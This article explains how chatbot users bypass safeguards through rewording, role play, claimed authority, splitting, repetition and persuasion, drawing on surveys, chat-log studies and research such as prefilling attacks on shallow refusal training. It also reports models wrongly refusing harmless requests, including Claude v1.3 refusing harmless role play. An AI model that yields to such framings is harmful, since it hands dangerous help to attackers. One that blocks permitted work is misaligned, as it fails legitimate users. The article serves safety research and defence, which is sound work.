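# How users get past chatbot safeguards by persistence and rewording, and what this means for layered protection

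## What stands between a chatbot user and a harmful answer?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to write a reply piece by piece. A model that can explain how a lock works can usually also explain how to defeat it. Companies that offer chatbots therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop chatbots from giving harmful output or people from using them to cause harm.

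The most visible safeguard is the refusal, in which the chatbot declines all or part of a request. Some users, including minors, then reword the request, present it as part of a story, or keep asking, and sometimes they get the answer. Because no single safeguard has stopped this, companies use several together, so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. They call this approach defence in depth.

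### One request, from account to review

A novelist, a worried car owner or a thief might ask a chatbot which methods car thieves use most. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), uses a nearly identical example to explain the company's policy, which lets the chatbot give a broad overview of commonly known methods but nothing more detailed. Five safeguards determine whether the user gets that overview, too much detail, or no answer. Nearly all public information about these safeguards comes from the companies that built them.

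The first safeguard is an age check on the account. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the hours of use and the age of the account. Users who are likely minors, or whose age is uncertain, get a teen version with tighter limits. An adult given this version by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. The age check affects only how strictly later safeguards treat the question about car thieves.

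The next safeguard is the instructions of the developer, meaning whoever builds a product on the model, such as a bank or a homework service. These instructions reach the model before the user's message. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) ranks OpenAI's rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. A homework service can restrict the chatbot to schoolwork, in which case it won't answer the question about thieves, but the service cannot switch off OpenAI's hard rules on matters like catastrophic risk and direct physical harm. The developer's instructions are only text, so they work only as far as training has taught the model to follow them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99% on automated tests in which a simulated user tries to override higher-ranking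 instructions.

The model itself then processes the question, together with the rest of the conversation. It can answer fully, answer in part or refuse, and it can offer crisis contacts if the user seems to be in distress. It cannot check who is asking, so it cannot distinguish the novelist from the thief if both type the same words. OpenAI acknowledges that the model rarely has information about a user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the answer.

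Classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that scan prompts or replies and flag or block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and a less capable model handles the request. But classifiers cover only chosen subjects. The ones Anthropic describes in most detail guard against cyberattacks, and a question about car thieves may well not trigger any of them.

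The last safeguard is monitoring, the review of conversations and accounts, during or after use, to detect misuse or danger and act on it. Automated systems flag suspicious activity and trained staff read it in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company can then close the account or, if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, notify the police. Although reviewers cannot take back an answer that the user already has, they can notice what no single message shows, for instance that the user who asked about car thieves has since asked about the cameras in a particular car park.

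This sequence makes most sense against harm that takes many steps. In its planning for biological weapons risks, OpenAI worries less about a single reply that gets past one safeguard, because it assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help and would run into refusals, blocks and bans along the way. That reasoning does not apply to every harm. A single answer can harm someone in a suicidal crisis, and a review the next day comes too late to prevent it.

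### How a model learns to refuse

A chatbot refuses some requests because its makers trained it to, not because a line of code tells it to decline whenever a user asks for a certain thing. A model that has only learned to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse.

Developers train the model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts paired with good replies, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, another system scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Under the older method, refusal training, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

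OpenAI changed the method with GPT-5 in August 2025, as Yuan and colleagues describe. In the first stage, the researchers attach the company's written policy on a subject to each prompt, and a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, uses the policy to reply. A second model filters out unsafe replies. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to reason from the policy without seeing it. The new model learns to answer harmless requests directly, to give a "safe completion" that stays general where the details would be dangerous, and to refuse with a brief reason and suggested alternatives.

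In the second stage, each reply gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is their product, r = h × s. The earlier question about car thieves can illustrate this with invented scores. A complete working guide might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.2 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.2. A general overview with advice on protecting one's own car might score 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.7, and training pushes the model towards replies like this.

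Training only changes how likely a model is to refuse. The model tends to refuse in situations that resemble its training examples, but nobody can predict exactly which situations will be similar enough. OpenAI acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation that arises in real use, and that a model may give the right replies in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

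Rewording a request can change whether a chatbot answers it. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, two prompts that asked for the same hazardous technical information in different words. It answered one in full and refused the other. They attribute this to refusal training that focused on the intent a prompt implies rather than the danger in the reply's content. They then compared two models, matched except that one had newer safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model with the newer training was safer on "dual-use" requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and about as safe as the other on openly malicious ones. This was a company's test of its own method, but the matched design gives fairly good evidence that the training caused the difference.

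Unlike a fixed rule, a model can respond differently to the same request, because it normally picks each piece of text with some randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes running one request for harmful instructions 20 times under different random settings, which produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. The researchers chose that prompt as an example of high instability, so it does not represent the average. The model's decisions were somewhat steadier for prompts with plainly harmful words.

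Newer models refuse harmful requests much more reliably, but still not every time. When OpenAI tested biology prompts on the model alone, with no classifiers around it, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe replies to the most severe prompts, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On harmless biology prompts, the score for not refusing fell from 0.989 to 0.978, so wrongful refusals roughly doubled from a low level. Safety and helpfulness can improve together, though. OpenAI reports that across its general safety tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely and harmless ones more helpfully.

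### What counts as a bypass

In an imaginary example, a bookshop has instructed its chatbot never to reveal how a detective novel ends. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot refuses. The reader then asks for help with an essay on the last chapter, and the reply names the murderer. This is a bypass, even if the essay is real, because the user has obtained what a safeguard was meant to withhold. If the reader invented the essay to get the name, it is also a jailbreak, which is a deliberate bypass through prompting. Reformulation means asking for the same thing again in other words or with another stated purpose. Role-play framing means presenting a request as part of a story, a character's speech or a hypothetical case.

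Anthropic treats "bypass" and "jailbreak" as synonyms, but distinguishing them is useful because a user who isn't trying to defeat the safeguards can still receive an answer that should have been withheld.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A narrow one unlocks a few outputs, such as the ending of one novel, while a universal one unlocks a wide range, such as everything the shop wanted kept back. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* adds that a universal jailbreak must work consistently.

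The success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals reached at least once. If the reader tries ten times on each of five novels, gets a name in 10 of the 50 attempts, and has at least one success for four of the novels, the success rate is 20% of attempts and 80% of goals. Companies often publish the share of attacks that the model withstood instead, which can also be counted either way. In its tests with repeated attempts, OpenAI uses the stricter count, crediting the model with a success only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt.

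A false positive is a harmless request or conversation that a safeguard blocks or flags. An example would be the bookshop's chatbot also refusing to tell a customer how many pages the novel has. Companies accept some false positives on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, because a wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through.

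People disagree about how much a user must extract before the word "jailbreak" applies. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what he presented as sensitive material from Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. The same month the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that this was at most a narrow jailbreak and that other public models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

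The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, has since released a first common scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the scale grades jailbreaks by what they unlock, how broad or powerful that capability is, how easily someone can use the technique, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that yields only what any search engine would supply ranks low on such a scale, however clever it is.

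### Four kinds of user

Very different people can bypass a safeguard in the same way. A malicious user knows what the answer is for and treats a refusal as an obstacle, so banning them makes sense. In its planning against cyber misuse, OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts, reusable jailbreaks, and harmful projects that a user splits into innocent-looking steps across sessions and accounts.

The curious user wants to understand something in the news, research a plot, or find out whether the chatbot will answer. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to discuss violence with people who have factual, historical or preventive reasons to ask, while leaving out operational detail. Someone may also be curious about the safeguards themselves and jailbreak a chatbot for sport, with no use for the answer.

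Security professionals are the clearest example of legitimate users whom a chatbot wrongly refuses. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's systems with the client's permission. Anthropic admits that this differs from crime only in who is doing the work and on whose authority, and a prompt cannot prove either. A tester who rewords a refused request is trying to correct a mistake, but in a log the exchange looks the same as an attack, with a refusal followed by a rewording and then an answer.

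A person in distress may get a chatbot to give an answer it should have withheld without trying to bypass its safeguards. In the harder conversations about self-harm and violence that OpenAI uses to test its models, the danger typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. Someone in crisis also needs a different response from someone who is deliberately evading the safeguards. Closing their account would not help them and may cut off a conversation in which they could have found help. OpenAI says that it aims to calm the situation and guide the person to real-world support. By late 2025, it was also routing conversations with signs of acute distress to models that it judged better suited to them.

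Much of the test evidence does not distinguish between these people. Yuan and colleagues sorted their prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious by wording alone, and they warn that judging intent is partly subjective and that their sorting leaned towards suspicion. OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra use automated attackers, which represent only malicious users. Success rates from such tests measure how well a safeguard holds up against a determined opponent, but they are weak evidence about what happens when a frightened teenager asks again because the first reply did not help.

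## What do ordinary users do when a chatbot refuses?

About a quarter of regular chatbot users in the UK have tried to get an answer that a chatbot had at first refused to give. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) bases this estimate on 906 weekly users who completed a survey in June and July 2024 and passed its quality checks. They were drawn from 3,270 screened adults, matched to the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, of whom 36% used a chatbot at least once a week.

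People may get round a refusal without thinking of it as jailbreaking, so the researchers first asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, then whether the user had tried to make it produce what it had refused, and finally why. Common reasons were curiosity, fun and a wish for the information. These are self-reports, and people with worse motives had reason not to mention them. The figure for users who tried to get past a refusal also includes people who tried only once and people who failed.

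### Six ways to ask again

Users who still want an answer after a chatbot refuses tend to do one of six things. The bookshop chatbot that must not reveal a detective novel's ending can illustrate them.

| Category | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New stated purpose | Gives a reason for wanting the answer | A reader says she is writing an essay on the last chapter |
| Fiction and role play | Puts the request inside a story, or gives the chatbot a character to play | A reader asks for a scene in which two booksellers discuss the ending |
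| Claimed authority | Claims a status that would permit the answer | A reader says he manages the shop |
| Disguised wording | Avoids the words most likely to bring a refusal | A reader asks which character could not appear in a sequel |
| Splitting | Asks for the answer in harmless-looking pieces | A reader asks what becomes of each suspect, one at a time |
| Plain repetition | Sends the same request again | A reader asks three times who the murderer is |

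Many prompts combine several techniques. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted and tested 448 jailbreak prompts that were already in circulation, mostly in online forums and among hobbyists. In 218 of them, the user told the model to imitate a different AI system with fewer restrictions, and in 141 the user set up a character or an imaginary situation. These two groups, about 80% of the prompts, depended mainly on some kind of pretence. Another 42 dictated the form of the reply, 37 mixed strategies and only 10 relied on disguising the user's intent. Collections like this overrepresent elaborate prompts, because few people would bother to post advice as simple as asking again.

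The researchers combined these prompts with harmful requests from a list of 161, sent them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and generated five replies to each combination. Human annotators graded the replies. The share of replies that succeeded ranged from 20% for prompts that dictated the form of the reply to 29% for mixed strategies. This count was generous because it included any reply that wasn't a refusal, even one with no useful information. The subject of the request made more difference than the strategy. Success rates ranged from 4% to 16% for sexually explicit content and from 31% to 40% for misinformation.

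### What chat logs show

The best public evidence of what people do in the minutes after a refusal comes from WildChat, a log of conversations with OpenAI's models. Collections of prompts can't show this. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to the models from April 2023 to users who agreed to have their conversations published. Their first full release held about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses.

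Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, used a later version with about 4.7 million conversations to study people who ask chatbots for stories. They identified 275,635 story prompts, of which 43.5% were explicit, meaning they contained sexual, fetish or bodily humour content. According to an automated detector, the models refused about 23% of the explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others.

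The researchers tracked each user's successive attempts by grouping prompts whose wording overlapped by at least half and linking each one to the most similar earlier prompt. In 94% of these links, the later prompt was in a new conversation. Anyone who studies only single conversations will therefore miss most of the rewording.

When a model refused a sensitive prompt, users sent the exact same prompt again as their next one within two hours 17% of the time. People also resend prompts for other reasons, such as to get another version of a story, but the rate after replies that were not refusals was roughly half as high, at 8%. For the average user, about 36% of the resends after a refusal got past it. Among users who retried both in the same conversation and in a new one, resends worked 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% of the time in a new one.

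Most rewording in this log probably has little to do with refusals. Users who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories revised the explicit ones more, in groups of related prompts that were 1.78 times as large. Among groups with no refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large. People were mostly adjusting plots and characters, so a long run of reworded prompts, even on a sexual theme, is poor evidence that someone is trying to get past a safeguard.

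Deliberate jailbreaks followed a different pattern. In 83% of the groups that contained one, the opening prompt was already a jailbreak, from which Deshmukh and colleagues infer that users typically jailbreak from the start rather than in reaction to a refusal. That inference is weaker than the figure suggests. If someone sends a short request, gets refused and then pastes in a long jailbreak prompt, the method would probably put the two prompts in separate groups because they share few words. The user may also have learned from refusals weeks earlier.

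Conversations with well-known jailbreak prompts seem to be rare, even in WildChat. Zhao and colleagues searched their log for the seven most prominent prompts that users had copied from the internet and found 9,845 uses. Even if each use was in a separate conversation, these would be less than 1% of all conversations in the log. The count leaves out less common prompts and any that users wrote themselves, so it is a minimum for deliberate jailbreaks. The prompt used from the most internet addresses (531) succeeded in only 16% of uses, while the other six succeeded in 38% to 71%. Success meant that an automated classifier flagged the reply as toxic, which is only weak evidence of whether the reply was useful.

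This figure is compatible with the survey's 25%, because the survey result includes anyone who has tried to get round a refusal even once. Such a person may have had hundreds of other conversations without doing so.

Neither figure can be extended to chatbot users in general. WildChat was free and required no account, which would appeal to people whose prompts might get an account closed. Users had to agree to publication, which gave people with private troubles a reason to stay away. The share of flagged messages varies widely with where conversations are collected. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and about 3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log, but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had chosen to share. Deshmukh and colleagues consider the skew difficult or impossible to measure, because companies keep the vast majority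 of such data to themselves. The survey avoids this bias, but it covers only adults and depends on their memory and candour.

### How users shared and improved jailbreaks in 2023

In ChatGPT's first year, a user who wanted a jailbreak could copy one. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places: three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by the labels users had given their own posts, and had three people check a sample of 400 prompts, who agreed almost perfectly. Of the 15,140 prompts collected, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

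Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept working on their prompts for more than 100 days and posted nine on average. The most active account posted 36 prompts over 250 days and adapted them to new models.

The researchers also sorted the prompts into 131 clusters with similar wording, which they called "communities". About 91% of the clusters held fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these smaller clusters over a period of 42 days. The 11 larger clusters lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts across seven sources.

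Users improved the prompts by trial and error. Someone posted a prompt, others reported in the comments whether it worked, and on one website users voted on it. People copied and varied the prompts that worked, and the rest usually soon disappeared. New jailbreaks generally appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites about 23 days later. By the autumn of 2023, however, the websites had become the main place to share them. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

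Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters, combining each prompt with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They tried every combination five times on each of six models. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time, 69% of attempts succeeded. But the model also answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, partly because the list included subjects it rarely refused, such as political lobbying and legal opinions. Much of the 69% therefore came from questions that didn't need a jailbreak.

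Five prompts succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. It may not have worked on ChatGPT for all that time, because the tests used versions of the two models from March 2023, while OpenAI was updating the public product. After one update in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts tested worked in fewer than 10% of attempts. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%, which suggests that the update had made the model better at resisting familiar wording but not the requests themselves.

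### How much skill a bypass takes

Yu and colleagues tested whether writing a jailbreak prompt, unlike copying one, takes skill. They recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, balanced the group by how much participants said they already knew about jailbreaking, and asked them to write their own prompts. Participants often succeeded regardless of their expertise in language models. The researchers then built a system in which an AI assistant helps produce such prompts, which would further reduce the skill needed.

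The participants were not typical chatbot users. Nearly two thirds were between 18 and 25, and none was over 45. They had also agreed to attempt a jailbreak, so their results show what people can do when asked to try, not how many would persist on their own after a refusal.

The models involved in both this experiment and the 2023 collection are several generations old, and a prompt copied from a 2023 forum would probably fail today. OpenAI has since switched to scoring replies for safety, which should have made changing the stated purpose of a request less effective, and companies have added classifiers. The older research still shows that the people who found bypasses were mostly not specialists, and that a working prompt could spread within weeks.

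A much larger analysis also found little sign of special skill. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, including WildChat and the records of two jailbreaking contests at the hacker conference DEF CON. It used an automated toxicity score, from 0 to 1, to identify jailbreaks. A conversation counted as an attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a success if the chatbot's side did too. By this measure, there were 110,229 attempts, about 5% of the conversations, and a third of the attempts succeeded.

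They drew a sample of 103,981 conversations from this pool and calculated 12 measures of complexity for the users' messages. Three measured length. Others measured vocabulary variety, reading level, how far a compression program could shrink the text, how well a small language model could predict it, and how closely each message followed from the one before.

With samples this large, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the researchers looked at the size of the differences instead. They used Cliff's delta:

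δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X is the value for a random message from one group and Y the value for a random message from the other. If δ is 0, neither group tends to have higher values, and if it is 1, every message in the first group scores higher than every message in the second. The researchers treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible, and 33 of their 36 comparisons fell in that range. The largest difference was in message length, which averaged 86 words in successful attempts and 46 in ordinary conversations (δ = 0.20). Ignoring ties, the message from the successful attempt would be longer in about 60% of random pairs.

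Creo and colleagues conclude that users have reached the limit of their own ingenuity and that there is no endless arms race. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, because their definition of a jailbreak relies on toxicity scores. A politely worded question about making a poison scores low and would count as ordinary conversation, while a user who swears at a chatbot and is sworn at in return would count as a successful jailbreak. The researchers therefore mainly compared rude or sexual conversations with other conversations. They chose this definition knowingly, because intent is hard to measure in a log.

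Message lengths support this reading. The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), about one and a half times the length of other shared prompts. The messages in the "successful" conversations averaged only 128 tokens, so most of them are very unlikely to have been carefully built jailbreak prompts. But the measures describe only the surface of a text, and a short, believable cover story may take more thought than a long, rambling one.

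In the WildChat data, which run from April 2023 to May 2024, the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly constant, but the toxicity of the chatbot's replies dropped in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. The researchers attribute the drop to model updates. If they are right, better safeguards reduced the toxic output users received even though users kept asking for much the same things.

### Legitimate users ask again too

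Someone with a harmless reason for asking a question that sounds harmful will naturally explain it after a refusal. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 models respond to such explanations. They started with 398 requests that look harmful and gave each one a harmless purpose. In one example, a user taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. Another model played the user in 5,970 conversations, following a script with seven kinds of follow-up. The user could explain the purpose, ask again with the purpose included, move to a related question, object to the refusal, rephrase the request without adding anything, stall, or acknowledge the reply.

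For each request, the researchers listed harmless information that would serve the user's real purpose, averaging 18 items. The models' first replies covered between 11% and 38% of the list, depending on the model. Coverage rose to between 37% and 75% by the end of conversations in which the user explained the purpose, and to between 15% and 50% when the user only objected, rephrased or stalled. The models already had the information, and explaining the purpose led them to give more of it.

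Some follow-ups worked much better than others. When users explained their purpose, the model's reply covered 16 percentage points more of the checklist than its average reply. When they asked again and included the purpose, it covered 15 points more, but when they objected or merely rephrased, it covered 7 points less. This fits the WildChat finding that resending a refused prompt in the same conversation seldom works, although WildChat recorded real users of older models and Zheng and colleagues simulated their users. Human raters judged 82% of the simulated messages natural. The experiment can show how models react to such messages, but not how often real people send them.

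Three of the follow-ups in this experiment are also ways to bypass a safeguard: giving a purpose, asking again with that purpose, and approaching the subject from another side. The only difference is whether the purpose is real. The researchers knew it was because they had assigned it. Neither the chatbot nor a later reviewer can determine this from the words, as with the security tester who rewords a refused request. Rewording alone therefore does not reveal intent, and treating it as a sign of misuse would penalise honest users for the step that most helps them get a useful answer.

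Believing every explanation can also lead a chatbot to give more harmful replies. The researchers scored each reply for harmfulness and counted the conversations that contained at least one harmful reply. When users explained themselves, the share for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 7.9% after the first reply to 12.2% by the end of the conversation. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it rose from 4.3% to 22.4%, and for Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 9.4% to 65%. Part of the increase arises because several replies offer more chances of a harmful one than a single reply does. But average harmfulness rose less when users explained nothing, so the explanations probably contributed. The differences between the models also show that the increase can be kept fairly small. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest increase, and its coverage of the checklist still rose from 20% to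 50%.

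## Why does rewording or role play change the answer?

A chatbot can refuse a question and then answer it as part of a story, though the answer is equally useful or dangerous either way. Only the wording has changed, so the cause must lie in how the model responds to it. Researchers have proposed several causes, mostly by testing models from outside, because companies seldom publish their training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

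### Helpfulness and refusal can conflict

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. One reply can usually satisfy all three aims, but some requests make them conflict.

Suppose a reader asks the bookshop's chatbot for a scene in which one bookseller tells another how the novel ends. In a plausible version of that scene, the bookseller names the murderer. Refusing to write it would obey the shop's rule but leave the request unfulfilled. Training has rewarded the model for both following instructions and obeying rules like this one, and the wording of the request affects which it does.

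Wei and colleagues tested this idea with 32 harmful requests taken from red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to defeat safeguards to find their weaknesses. GPT-4 answered 3% of the unmodified requests. When the researchers added style instructions that made a refusal harder to phrase, it answered 25%. When they reversed those instructions to encourage the usual phrases of a refusal, it answered none. The two sets of instructions were about equally long and odd, so their content must have made the difference.

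Combining techniques worked far better. The strongest combination got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to answer 81%, and for every request, at least one of the 28 techniques worked on each model. An answer counted if it was on topic, whether or not it was accurate. Both models are long out of date, so we can infer little about today's chatbots from these percentages.

The researchers argued that larger models would not remove the conflict, because it comes from what training rewards. OpenAI's newer method changes the reward by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score. This should reduce the conflict, but only where the system that scores the replies detects the danger. The model also still has the tendencies it acquired from learning to continue text.

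### The model understands more than its refusal training covers

Wei and colleagues also pointed out that refusal training uses far fewer examples and a narrower range of wording than a model's initial training, which includes many languages, technical jargon and computer formats. The model may therefore be able to interpret a request without having learned to refuse it in that form. If the bookshop had trained its chatbot to refuse thousands of English questions about who the murderer is, the chatbot might still answer the same question in Welsh.

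A more capable model can be more vulnerable to reworded requests. When researchers put their requests into an unusual written form, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of them and harmful answers to only 3%. GPT-4, which could read that form, gave harmful answers to 34%. Role play worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the most effective prompt succeeded with 97% of the requests, compared with 75% on GPT-4.

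Developers can fill a known gap with more training examples, but the model may learn only the wording in those examples. This would explain why Shen and colleagues could make the prompts they had collected effective again by changing a tenth of the words. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. This applies to classifiers too, since a classifier must be able to interpret a request in order to flag it.

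### Refusals depend heavily on their first words

A third cause has to do with how a model writes. It produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For a harmful request x and a harmful reply that begins with the token h₁, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(reply | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of reply | x, h₁)

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained model starts a harmful reply with a probability of 0.8 and, once it has started, finishes it with a probability of 0.9, so the product is 0.72. If training cuts only the first probability, to 0.01, the product falls to 0.009 and the model looks safe. But if anything gets the model past the opening, it still finishes the harmful reply with a probability of 0.9.

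In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in two small models with public weights, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. They compared each safety-trained model with the same model before safety training and measured how much their predictions differed at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on.

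The researchers then changed the openings of the replies directly. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful replies to 69% of 330 harmful instructions, but this fell to 2% when the researchers started its replies with a short apology and refusal. The safety-trained version normally gave no harmful replies. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42% of cases, rising to 57% with 40 tokens.

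Someone typing into a chat window normally cannot write the start of the chatbot's reply, but the wording of their request can affect it. Role play may work partly because a story naturally opens with a description or a line of dialogue, not an apology. A model also picks its tokens with some randomness, so it will occasionally begin without a refusal. This could help explain why some users in WildChat got an answer by sending the same prompt again.

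To extend the training's effect further into a reply, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. They trained the Llama 2 chat model on these together with ordinary requests. After that, supplying five harmful tokens succeeded in 3% of cases instead of 42%, and supplying 40 succeeded in 4.5% instead of 57%. The model became only slightly less useful, winning 49.5% of the time in a standard comparison with an older model, down from 51.8%. But prompts that a computer had optimised to defeat the model still succeeded in 18% of cases, down from 37%.

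Later research suggests that this kind of repair moves the weak point further into the reply. In tests for *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), supplying the first 25 tokens of a harmful reply cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate also collapsed when the harmful opening was long enough. The researchers' remedy needs no retraining. During writing, it inserts tokens that lead the model to reassess the reply so far, which kept refusal rates near 100% however far the harmful text had gone.

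*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the weakness to language models' general tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written. On this account, protecting the opening is not always enough, because a reply can turn harmful later. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) likewise argues that safety training should cover every stage of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the decision whether to answer early, but has the model write an assessment of the request first. This spread the effect of training across the assessment instead of concentrating it in the first few words.

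These repairs have worked well in their inventors' own tests. But they all rely on the model recognising that a request is harmful, and sometimes the request does not contain enough information to tell.

### The same words can come from different people

A novelist, a nurse and an attacker can all ask how a certain poison affects the body, and a chatbot cannot tell them apart from the question alone. Each can explain why they are asking, but an attacker can lie, and the chatbot usually cannot check the explanation the way a pharmacist can check a prescription with the doctor who wrote it.

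Ignoring stated purposes would not solve this, because the right answer to the same question sometimes depends on who is asking and why. A school might want its chatbot to give pupils hints and teachers full solutions. If someone asks for the full solution to question 7 on next week's worksheet, a hint is better for a pupil, who would learn more from it, but a teacher writing the marking scheme needs the solution. A chatbot that disregards every claim to be a teacher fails the real teachers, but if it believes every claim, any pupil can get the solutions by adding one sentence.

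Which error is worse depends on how many claims are true and how much is at stake. Let p be the share of claimants who are honest, b the benefit of answering an honest one and c the harm of answering a dishonest one. Believing the claim does more good than harm on average if

p × b > (1 − p) × c

If 90% of the people who claim to be teachers are telling the truth, and helping an honest claimant does as much good as helping a dishonest one does harm, believing them is the better policy. But if the harm were 1,000 times as large as the good, more than 99.9% of claimants would have to be honest. A chatbot should therefore give a stated purpose a lot of weight when someone asks for a worksheet, but very little when the request involves biological weapons. The share of honest claimants can also fall, because more pupils will claim to be teachers once they discover that it works.

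A model that reacts only to a request's framing can refuse harmless requests too, as an early version of Claude did. The role-play prompt that succeeded with 75% of harmful requests on GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. But when Wei and colleagues put a harmless question into the same kind of framing, Claude refused that as well. It also remained vulnerable to other jailbreak techniques.

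A chatbot can avoid some of these judgements by looking at what the user would get instead of who is asking. The most direct evidence comes from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). In one test, Jordan changed only who would benefit from each request. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the versions that would help other people and 76.5% of the self-serving ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

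Models answered much more consistently when a request asked for an explanation instead of something usable. Jordan took 265 requests for instructions, code, a message to send or other usable material, which models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A rewritten version of each asked for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries, whereas about 29 would have been expected if the rewriting had made no difference. The user gets an explanation rather than the thing the safeguard withheld, so this is not a bypass. This kind of answer resembles OpenAI's safe completions.

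The experiment had no control set of rewritten requests that still asked for something usable, so rewording itself could account for some of the effect. The beneficiary test also covered only one model. Zheng and colleagues found that stated purposes matter in some conversations, but their simulated users told the model what they needed to know, while Jordan's changes specified only who would benefit.

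### Persuading a chatbot

Users can also add social pressure without changing what they ask for. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. It complied with 33% of the requests without persuasion and 72% of those with it.

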